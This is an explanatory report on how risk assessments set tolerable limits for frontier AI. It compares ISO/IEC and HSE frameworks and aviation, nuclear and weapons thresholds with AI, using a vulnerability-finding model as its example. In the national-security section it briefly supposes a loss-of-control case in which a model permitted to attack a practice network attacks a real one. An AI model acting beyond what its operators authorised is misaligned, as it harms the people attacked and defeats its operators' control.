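# Tolerable Risk in AI: How Risk Assessments Decide Which Hazards to Accept

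## What does it mean to accept a risk?

Accepting a risk means deciding to go ahead with an activity even though it may cause harm. Engineers, regulators and company boards often make such decisions, because every machine, medicine and building carries some danger that no redesign will remove. A risk assessment informs the decision but does not determine it. Assessors can report how likely a chemical plant is to leak and how many people live downwind, but somebody must then decide whether to run the plant as it is, spend money on improving it, or close it. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems face the same choice, above all with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

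Much of the vocabulary comes from two international documents. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is advice from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to people who write safety standards for products. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, is a guideline for any organisation and any type of risk, and a committee is reviewing a draft of its next edition. Neither document is specific to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on both to examine how developers manage the risks of frontier AI, and notes that most AI-specific risk standards predate such systems.

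### Hazard, risk and residual risk

An AI model that finds vulnerabilities in software, meaning flaws that let an outsider break into a program or take control of it, can help a hospital's engineers find and repair flaws in their own systems. It can also help a criminal find flaws to exploit in those systems.

The model's ability is a hazard, which ISO/IEC defines as a "potential source of harm". A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC divides the likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, whether an event that can cause harm occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the hospital, exposure depends on how much flawed software it runs. The event is an attacker getting a working attack before the engineers repair that software. Back-up systems and a neighbouring hospital with spare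 beds limit the damage. The model's developer controls little of this, which is one reason testing the model alone cannot establish the risk.

ISO uses a wider definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", under which a risk can even be welcome. That suits a company weighing its own plans, but it groups threats to revenue with threats to strangers' lives. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the narrower definition, in terms of harm, because protecting human life is the main objective in safety-critical work, and this report does the same.

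Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are in place, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as a locked door or a filter on a model's answers. ISO cautions that safeguards may not always have the intended or assumed effect, so an estimate of residual risk should reflect how they perform in practice. If a developer bars suspicious customers, for example, the residual risk depends on how many of them get through anyway.

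Many people take "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong, so ISO/IEC advises authors to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Anyone who calls an AI model safe in this sense is making a judgement about how much remaining risk people should tolerate.

### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risk

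ISO/IEC treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms for the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between the two terms in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE wrote the document for the general public after the head of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor called for published guidelines on tolerable risk.

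HSE defines tolerating a risk as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk do not consider it negligible, and they keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that people will take more or less as it stands. HSE put a person's annual chance of being killed by lightning at one in ten million, and observed that people take a few simple precautions and otherwise ignore the risk.

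Intolerable risks are those a regulator must refuse, either because the risk is too great or because the outcome is too unacceptable, according to HSE. A regulator could use the second ground to refuse an activity whose worst result is improbable but ruinous. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could have a major accident, describes the scheme as three regions. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only when they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that British regulators apply by weighing the cost of reducing the risk further against the benefit.

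The difference in wording matters somewhat less than it seems, since ISO/IEC also calls for a review of the tolerable level whenever new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable. But HSE's usage makes it clearer that a manager who accepts a tolerable risk takes on continuing work, which accepting a negligible risk does not require. The definition also implies that a risk can stop being tolerable without growing. If hospitals acquired another tool that found the same flaws and was of little use to criminals, the vulnerability-finding model would be as dangerous as before, but the reason for tolerating it would be gone.

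### The risk assessment loop

The two international documents set out much the same procedure in different words. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Set the scope and the criteria: who will use the system and for what, which misuse is foreseeable, and how much risk may be accepted.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could lead to harm.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
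4. Compare the estimate with the criteria.
5. Accept the risk, or reduce it and return to step 2, or abandon the activity.

The developer of the vulnerability-finding model begins with the intended use, which is defence, and with what ISO/IEC calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO/IEC's examples are children, elderly people and persons with disabilities, but the definition also seems to fit criminals and spies, since it is easy to predict that criminals will want this model. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier AI are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

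Next the developer writes down a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is acceptable. A criterion expressed in words might be that releasing the model must not enable people without specialist skills to shut down a hospital.

Identifying hazards then turns up more than the obvious one. A list of unrepaired flaws that the model has found is itself dangerous if it leaks. A defender's scan might crash old medical equipment. ISO/IEC asks for hazards to be identified at every stage of a product's life, including installation, maintenance and disposal. Maintenance matters a good deal for this kind of software because each update can change what the model can do.

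Suppose the assessors conclude that the model gives unskilled attackers substantial help and that hospitals are slow to repair their systems. The inherent risk does not meet the criterion, so the developer has to reduce it. ISO/IEC ranks the ways to do this, starting with a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, and last, information for users. Experience shows that protection built into a product tends to last, but even well-designed guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. For AI, the rough equivalents are a model that lacks the dangerous ability, then vetting customers and blocking suspicious requests, then terms of use.

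Finding a software flaw to repair it begins with the same work as finding one to exploit it, so a developer who removes a model's ability to find flaws also removes the benefit. The developer then has to fall back on guards, for instance by offering the model only to vetted defenders and giving software makers a head start on repairs. The assessors must then repeat the assessment and check whether the safeguards create new risks, because ISO/IEC warns that a measure against one risk may produce another that is intolerable. For example, a small clinic that fails the vetting may wait months for protection, while attackers find a different tool.

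If the second estimate meets the criterion, the developer can accept the residual risk and keep monitoring it. But the estimate may still not meet the criterion after one or more rounds of risk reduction. ISO/IEC's written steps end with an instruction to reduce the risk until it is tolerable, and they don't cover a risk that nobody can reduce far enough. But ISO's options for treating a risk include deciding not to start or continue the activity, and HSE's first test likewise lets a regulator refuse it. For the developer, that means keeping the model off the market or not building it.

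### Why the criteria come first

ISO's process sets the criteria before the assessment, and Ziosi and colleagues keep that order for frontier AI. One reason is that assessors need the criterion to know what to measure. The more important reason is that developers have an incentive to set a lenient limit once they have results. By then, the developer has spent the money, announced a date and perhaps watched a rival release something similar, so the limit will tend to fall just beyond whatever the assessors found. This can happen without bad faith, because a borderline result always leaves room for argument and most of the people involved want the same answer.

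One objection is that frontier AI changes too quickly for anyone to fix criteria in advance. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that organisations always know enough at the start even to set their objectives, and they point out that objectives depend on what later stages of the assessment uncover. A developer who wrote criteria for a model that explains flaws may discover that the model can also exploit those flaws unaided.

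Both points can hold if the developer revises the criteria between rounds, recording each change and the reasons for it, and doesn't change them while deciding on a result. Discovering a new hazard is a good reason to revise the criteria, but disliking the result is not. A fair check is whether the developer would have made the same change if the model had passed. If a round reveals a hazard the criteria don't cover, the sensible course is to delay the decision, write the missing criterion and run the comparison again.

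### The limit, the performance criterion and the accepting authority

"The model met our criteria" can mean several things, and readers of a company's safety report need to know which.

The limit in the example is that people without specialist skills should not be able to shut down a hospital with the model's help. Nobody can observe before release whether this limit on real-world harm holds, so the developer needs a performance criterion. This is a measurable standard that the model or its safeguards must meet. It might require that untrained volunteers using the model with its safeguards on do no better at breaking into a replica of a hospital network than volunteers without the model. A pass is evidence that the limit holds, but how strong that evidence is depends on how closely the trial resembles a real attack. A pass shows little if the volunteers had an afternoon and real criminals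 would have a month.

Frontier AI developers mostly set their risk criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the context, such as who is likely to attack, which weakens the link between the threshold and actual harm.

Even after a limit has been set and a test run against it, an accepting authority must decide whether to accept the residual risk. This is the person or body entitled to make that decision and answerable for it. The engineer who ran the trial can vouch for its result but has no standing to decide that hospital patients should live with the remaining risk. ISO places the authority within the organisation, where top management establishes how much risk of which type the organisation may take and names "risk owners",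 individuals with the authority to manage it. HSE instead holds that the final judgement belongs with the people who have to bear the risk, not with experts alone, and that these people act through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. It gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living nearby while others further away share the benefits.

The two answers can coexist when a factory owner decides within limits that Parliament has set. Where no public body has set a limit, a company's managers accept risks on behalf of people who have never heard of them. The hospital's patients are in roughly this position if the developer decides alone.

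### What gives an AI system national-security implications

An AI system has national-security implications when it could cause or enable harm that would weaken a state's ability to defend itself or keep essential services running. The vulnerability-finding model meets this definition in several ways, and each changes the assessment.

Misuse by adversaries is the most obvious risk. A hostile government can use the model to attack power grids and military networks as easily as a criminal can use it to attack a hospital. Ziosi and colleagues list offensive cyber capability among the ways frontier AI worsens threats to national security.

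Theft of the model is different because it removes safeguards. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's vetting, monitoring or filters. The residual risk then rises back towards the inherent risk. Only protections built into the model have much chance of surviving, and even those may not last if the thief can retrain it.

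A third route is failure in military use. An armed force might rely on the model to check a weapon's software, and the model might miss a critical flaw. No enemy would be involved until later. The last route is loss of control, in which a system takes consequential actions that its operators did not authorise and cannot easily stop. For example, a model with permission to test attacks on a practice network could also attack a real one.

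Failure in military use resembles the problems safety engineers usually study, but misuse and theft involve a person trying to cause harm, which makes their likelihood much harder to estimate. When a pump fails from wear, engineers can count past failures of similar pumps, test new ones until they break, and expect next year to be roughly like last year. If two pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is the product of their separate chances of failure, so a spare greatly reduces the risk. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and tries again after a failure. A method that gets past the first barrier may also work on the second, so a second barrier adds far less protection than a spare pump does. The number of attempts depends on motives that can change suddenly with a war or a ransom payment, and publishing an assessment of the defences may influence where the next attack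 falls.

The contrast has limits. Engineers also struggle to estimate the likelihood of rare failures and of a single cause disabling several parts at once, and common crimes leave records that insurers can use. ISO allows for such cases by defining likelihood broadly enough to include subjective and qualitative judgements. For the vulnerability-finding model, assessors can ask separately how likely a capable group is to succeed if it tries and how likely such a group is to try. Trials can partly answer the first question. Answering the second requires knowledge of particular adversaries, which an intelligence agency may have when the developer, who is about to accept the risk, does not.

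## How do other dangerous industries set tolerable limits?

People who want numerical limits on the risk from AI often cite aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons, where engineers have used such limits for decades. Many of these limits are one in a million or one in a billion, but they are different quantities because some are chances per flight hour and others are chances per year or per accident. Each limit also came from its own calculation or compromise.

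### Aviation

An airliner's manufacturer must show that any failure of its systems that could destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which in figures means about one in a billion per flight hour. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the rule, the figure goes back to British regulators who were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned in steps:

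1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them resulted from faults in aircraft systems, such as flight controls or electrical power. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.
3. Analysing every hazard to check that total was too laborious. The regulators assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

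In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of one tenth was a rough estimate, and the figure of one hundred was a convenient assumption. The calculation implies that the existing accident rate was good enough, but it includes no other judgement about how many deaths passengers will accept. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It also almost never accepts a design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

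Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Class of failure | Typical effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

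To show compliance, the manufacturer lists what each system does, works out what would happen if it failed, and puts each failure in one of these classes. For the worst classes, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and traces the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If control is lost only when two separate channels both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which passes. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently, so the FAA expects separate studies of anything that could disable both, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a design error they share. Even a low enough calculated probability is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen anyway.

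The FAA does not use probabilities to assess every hazard. Nobody can test every state of a complex computer system, so the FAA accepts controls on how engineers specify, write and check it, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or mechanics, so the manufacturer must instead show that the crew will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. Evacuations differ so much that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for analysing some emergency evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

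### Britain's three bands

The British approach begins with a person instead of a machine. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives figures for the boundaries between its three regions of risk:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, a risk of death is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.
- Between those limits and 1 in a million a year, it is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
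- Below 1 in a million a year, for workers and public alike, it is broadly acceptable.

These figures are the chance that one individual dies in a year because of the activity, not the frequency of accidents. HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a dangerous plant.

HSE justified the lower boundary by comparing it with everyday risks. People face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and they accept risks of around one in a million from gas and electricity because both are useful. HSE took the upper boundary from its earlier guidance on nuclear power. It judged 1 in 1,000 to be the highest risk that any large group of workers could tolerate for much of a working life, and set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000.

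HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, 1 in 12,984 workers died in farming, forestry, hunting and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Both rates were far below the limit, so a regulator who relied on the limit alone would not have required either industry to reduce its risks.

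The ALARP test therefore decides most cases. It comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE explains in its guidance for inspectors that the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing that this burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

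Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year, and a new machine guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent an expected 0.02 deaths. HSE's 2001 benchmark for the value of preventing a death was about £1 million, so the benefit is worth £20,000. If the guard costs £30,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would probably still have to fit it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs £2 million, the employer could refuse. HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, although it holds that the ratio should rise with the risk. It also disregards whether a particular employer can afford the measure.

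*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of high-risk industries, expands ALARP as "as low as reasonably possible", using "possible" instead of "practicable". That loses the distinction made in the case, where one judge held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible".

Inspectors seldom do this calculation for everyday hazards. Instead, they compare what an employer does with good practice that HSE already recognises. HSE cautions that a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. Operators of major hazard sites can rely on up-to-date codes and standards when a risk is broadly acceptable, but HSE requires a case-specific argument when the risk falls in the middle band.

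In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how industry applies these figures. One easy mistake is to compare the limit on a person's total risk with the estimate for a single type of accident. A worker exposed to 20 types of accident, each with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing him, faces a total annual risk of about 1 in 500, twice the limit of 1 in 1,000.

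A activity with a low risk of death may still need further controls. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. The historic risk of death was low, but consultation had confirmed that the public wanted such controls. HSE also applies a separate criterion to accidents that could kill many people at once. HSE (2025) was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework.

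### Nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), works within the same framework. Its inspectors judge plants against ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which sets two levels for many of its numerical targets. New plants should at least meet the basic safety level, and inspectors need not press for further improvements once a plant meets the basic safety objective.

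Some of these targets limit radiation dose rather than the risk of death. For faults that engineers must design the plant to withstand, ONR's basic safety level depends on how often the fault is likely to begin. A person outside the site should receive a dose of no more than 1 millisievert from a fault expected more than once in 1,000 years. The level is 10 millisieverts for a fault expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for anything rarer. Like the FAA, ONR allows worse consequences only as they become less likely. ONR has since put its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) out for consultation.

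Developers can use such targets long before a reactor runs. EDF Energy adopted the British regulator's targets as design objectives for its planned reactors and compared them with the calculated risk to a member of the public from possible accidents.

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started instead from the risks people already face, and decided that living near a reactor should add very little to them. For an average person within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 people a year, the first goal limits the added risk to 1 in 2 million a year.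 The NRC had to choose the percentage by judging what counts as a small addition, because no engineering calculation could produce it.

Nobody can observe a risk that small among a plant's neighbours, so the regulator also considers how often accidents are likely to happen at the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan give the US figures as less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and less than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. They report that France uses a stricter figure for reactor failure. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the US core-damage figure would have a damaged core about once a century. The 1986 goals are policy aims that guide the NRC's decisions, although Behrens and Özcan describe the US figures as requirements. Meeting the goals is not enough for a plant to obtain a licence.

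Analysts estimate the frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment, which resembles aviation's fault trees but also covers what happens after a pump or power supply fails. Unlike the FAA, they usually include estimates of operator error.

### Nuclear weapons

The US nuclear weapons programme has similarly limited its risk by setting a maximum chance that a weapon explodes by accident. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* describes how this began, with a 1955 Army study that compared accidental nuclear explosions to the earthquakes, floods and tornadoes of the previous 50 years. The Army inferred that a country that had survived those disasters could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate.

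On that basis, the United States as a whole could accept a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accidental explosion above 10 megatons, and a 1 in 125 chance each year of one between 1 and 10 kilotons. The proposed rate for explosions below 1 kiloton was one every 20 years, which implies a 40% chance of at least one in a decade.

A 1957 military report already questioned comparing nuclear accidents with natural disasters, because the public sees an earthquake as unavoidable but would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident. Hellman also questions the arithmetic. If natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year, the accident rate allowed for the largest weapons would produce the same average yearly toll only if a single explosion killed 50 million people.

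By the late 1960s, different agencies were quoting probabilities for one weapon or for all of them, per year or per lifetime, and with or without the chance of an accident happening in the first place. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, explains that this made it hard to tell whether a weapon met its limit. Two bomber crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, had also scattered radioactive material over wide areas. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Department official who chaired the committee overseeing nuclear weapons, set the limits that still apply. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives them as maximum probabilities of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT:

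- In normal storage and operation, 1 in a billion per weapon over its whole lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, 1 in a million per weapon each time it is exposed to them.

The second figure assumes that an accident has already happened. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, and 32 accidents at exactly that limit would carry about a 1 in 31,000 chance of an explosion. The total risk therefore depends on how often the armed forces crash aircraft with weapons on board, which Walske's limit does not control. The day after the Greenland crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, which reduced the number of such accidents without changing the weapons.

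The Walske criteria are also limited to malfunctions of the weapon's components when no one has sent an arming signal. Other controls cover sabotage and unauthorised orders.

When Walske wrote, nobody could show that a weapon met his limits. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, concluded that they couldn't estimate the odds because there had been too few accidents and the range of possible accidents was too wide. Their tests then showed that circuit boards and switches meant to block electricity behaved unpredictably in fires. In a 1961 crash in North Carolina, three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or activated, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

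The engineers changed the design so that its safety depended less on predicting the accident. They enclosed the parts that could set off the weapon in a barrier against stray energy. A "strong link", a mechanical switch in that barrier, lets energy through only after receiving a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs in order to explode. It fails at a much lower temperature than the barrier does, so a fire should disable the weapon before breaching the barrier.

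Weaver explains that a one-in-a-million failure rate is manageable when two safety subsystems share the burden. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both will fail together once in a million, provided that they really are independent. Wolfgang points out that testing a single subsystem to one in a million would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves would ever need.

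The limit was slow to take full effect. The armed forces had objected in the 1950s that extra safety switches might stop a weapon from working when needed, and later neither they nor the laboratories wanted to pay for refitting old weapons. In 1990 only about half the stockpile had the new design. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which presents an expert panel's recommendations, adds that most of the weapons then in service would have to be modified or retired to meet modern criteria, and that for some of them the data for a credible analysis did not exist.

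### From a tolerable risk to a required failure rate

Engineers in many other industries divide up a risk in the same way, using an international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508. It applies to devices such as an automatic valve that shuts off fuel when pressure in a tank rises too high. The standard does not say how much risk is tolerable. It takes that figure from elsewhere and turns it into a demand on the device:

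required probability of failure = tolerable frequency of harm ÷ frequency of harm without the device

Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise far enough to cause a fatal explosion once in 20 years if nothing stopped it, and the operator will tolerate one such explosion in 100,000 years. Dividing 0.00001 by 0.05 gives 0.0002, so the valve may fail to close on no more than one in 5,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it. The result falls into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

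| Level | Probability that a rarely used safeguard fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The valve needs SIL 3. For safeguards that work continuously or very often, the standard instead uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which for SIL 4 is between one in a billion and one in 100 million. A SIL is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which of the two scales applies.

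The calculation deals with random failures, such as a corroded spring. Software does not wear out, and a programming error causes the same fault every time the same conditions arise. For such errors, the standard prescribes design, review and testing methods that become stricter at each level. A high SIL for software therefore largely reflects how carefully people wrote and checked it, since nobody has measured its failure rate directly.

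### Can AI borrow these limits?

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) discussed this question at the AI Action Summit in Paris with AI developers, researchers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports two main objections to setting similar limits for AI. Frontier AI is new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents. It is also general-purpose, which makes its risks hard to estimate. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

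The objection about data is strong, but AI's lack of separately testable parts is a bigger difficulty than the shortage of disasters. Reactor engineers have seen very few damaged cores, yet they can estimate how often damage will occur because they have records for thousands of pumps and valves and understand how those parts combine. A trained AI model consists of a huge number of weights, and nobody can test them one at a time and add up the results to find how often the model will help an attacker.

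The risks of a general-purpose model are also harder to estimate because customers can put it to uses its developer never considered. An aircraft's safety analysis covers the operating conditions that its flight manual allows, and pilots are trained to stay within them. An AI developer can restrict access and permitted uses, as with the vulnerability-finding model. This makes some estimates more feasible but gives up part of the model's value.

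AI designs also change faster. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis, and it can often rely on years of experience with similar equipment in service. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so evidence about the old model may be of little use in assessing the new one.

Regulators in the older industries could also enforce their limits. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies must demonstrate that they meet it, and outside inspectors check. For AI, they found mainly voluntary commitments and self-governance. Governments can fill this institutional gap without waiting for better science. They have often filled such gaps late. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for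 federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures earlier in the decade.

Even where all of these conditions hold, it is harder to set limits for deliberate attacks. The FAA's figures cover equipment failures, and the Walske criteria exclude anyone who deliberately sends an arming signal, but much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse. Suppose the developer of the vulnerability-finding model would tolerate one hospital shutdown in 20 years, and expects 50 attempts a year that would succeed if its filter did not stop them. By the method of IEC 61508, the filter may miss at most one attempt in 1,000. But attackers adapt, so the number of attempts and the filter's miss rate will be less stable than the figures for a pressure valve.

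These differences are strong reasons not to copy a figure such as one in a billion into AI policy, but much weaker reasons not to set a limit at all. Walske set his limit before anyone could verify that weapons met it. Engineers trying to meet it discovered that parts they trusted failed in fires, and then designed weapons around components whose behaviour they could predict. A developer who adopted a limit on the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack could similarly divide it among safeguards, see which had to be most reliable, and find out where evidence was missing.

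However, engineers in the weapons programme had an advantage that AI developers mostly lack. They could choose a material with a known melting point, whereas nobody knows of a comparable property that would reliably disable an AI model in the wrong hands. People may also assume that a limit is being met when nobody has verified it. For more than two decades after 1968, the United States kept some weapons in service that did not meet the standard, even though the military had told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was practically impossible. Some participants at the Paris summit also worried that precise probabilities can hide the value judgements behind them.

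The FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment may be a better precedent for much of AI than its one-in-a-billion rule. The FAA could not define evacuation scenarios well enough to calculate a probability, so it required specific features and demonstrations instead of setting a numerical limit. An AI regulator could do the same for misuse, such as by requiring protection against theft of a model's weights. It could then reserve numerical failure rates for safeguards that it can test repeatedly under realistic conditions.

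## How much risk from AI should be tolerated, and compared with what?

Anyone who sets a limit on catastrophic risk from AI has to choose a level, and regulators in older industries have several ways to do this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three main ones: looking at the risks people already take, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Regulators can also ask the public what level is acceptable. Whoever sets the limit must then decide whether it covers all the risk from a system or only what the system adds to existing risk, and this choice can matter more than the level itself.

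Experts have no clear favourite among the methods for setting limits on AI risk. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing limits on expert opinion scored 0.63, on other industries' limits 0.61 and on cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02.

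A risk limit also means little unless it is clear which harms it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which Koessler and colleagues point out is about the same total. Similarly, an AI developer who set the same limit separately for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept about three times that limit overall. The time period matters too. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would suit a company's planning, but it would exclude harm from a biological weapon that took several years to build.

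### What people already accept

The first method infers what risks people accept from how they behave. If millions of people drive knowing roughly how dangerous it is, a regulator can infer that they accept that much risk in return for getting about. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes an informal comparison of this kind: some AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

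Inferring which risks are tolerable from those people already accept works least well for the AI risks that matter most. A driver benefits from the journey and can choose to stay at home, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that somebody else started with an AI model's help. Using a chatbot does not show that a person accepts this risk either, because the risk would be just as large if that person stopped. Everyday risks also kill people separately, so society carries on and can learn from each death.

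People's behaviour is better evidence that a level of risk is too high than that it is acceptable. If people refuse a risk when they are free to choose and would receive the benefit themselves, it is difficult to justify imposing the same risk on people who have no choice.

### Limits copied from other industries

Most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits already used in another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. That may be why so many of them limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that figure than it looks, since regulators who copied it did not arrive at it independently.

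There is much less agreement about accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the risk that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. For the transport of dangerous substances, British safety regulators treated 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office's corresponding limits were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The different activities may explain some of this gap, but a developer looking for a precedent could still choose between acceptable levels that differ by a factor of 100,000.

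Copying a risk limit from another industry also means copying a judgement about benefits. When US regulators set safety goals for nuclear power, they compared it with coal, because people would otherwise get their electricity from coal. It is hard to say what a general-purpose AI model should be compared with. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave moderate support to using other industries' limits, and slightly stronger support (0.82) to the statement that those limits may not apply to AI.

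### Weighing costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis takes the benefits of the particular technology into account. Few regulators other than maritime ones have used it systematically to set a limit. Maritime regulators used airline revenue to estimate how much economic value aviation produces for each death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. If aviation earned $1 billion for each death, a type of shipping that earned $5 billion a year would be allowed up to five deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the benefit might be scientific advances that no company gets paid for.

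Economists have applied the method to human extinction. Charles Jones of Stanford University describes a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Each year of running it raises everybody's consumption by about 10% for good, but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing for another year as long as

10% > 1% × V

where V is how many times more people value a year of life than the goods and services they consume in it. Jones starts V at 6. It rises as people get richer, because another holiday adds less to a life that is already comfortable, while death would cost them more.

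Much depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction (log utility), V reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people consume about 50 times as much as at the start, and the chance that the AI has killed everyone is about one in three. Jones was surprised that people with these preferences would take such a gamble, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*.

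Small changes to the assumptions change the answer substantially. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than the 10% gain, so the society should never switch the AI on. If the risk stays at 1% but satisfaction levels off somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of the 1 implied by log utility), the society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Since nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, people can use the calculation to find which assumptions they need to debate, but not to set a limit on risk.

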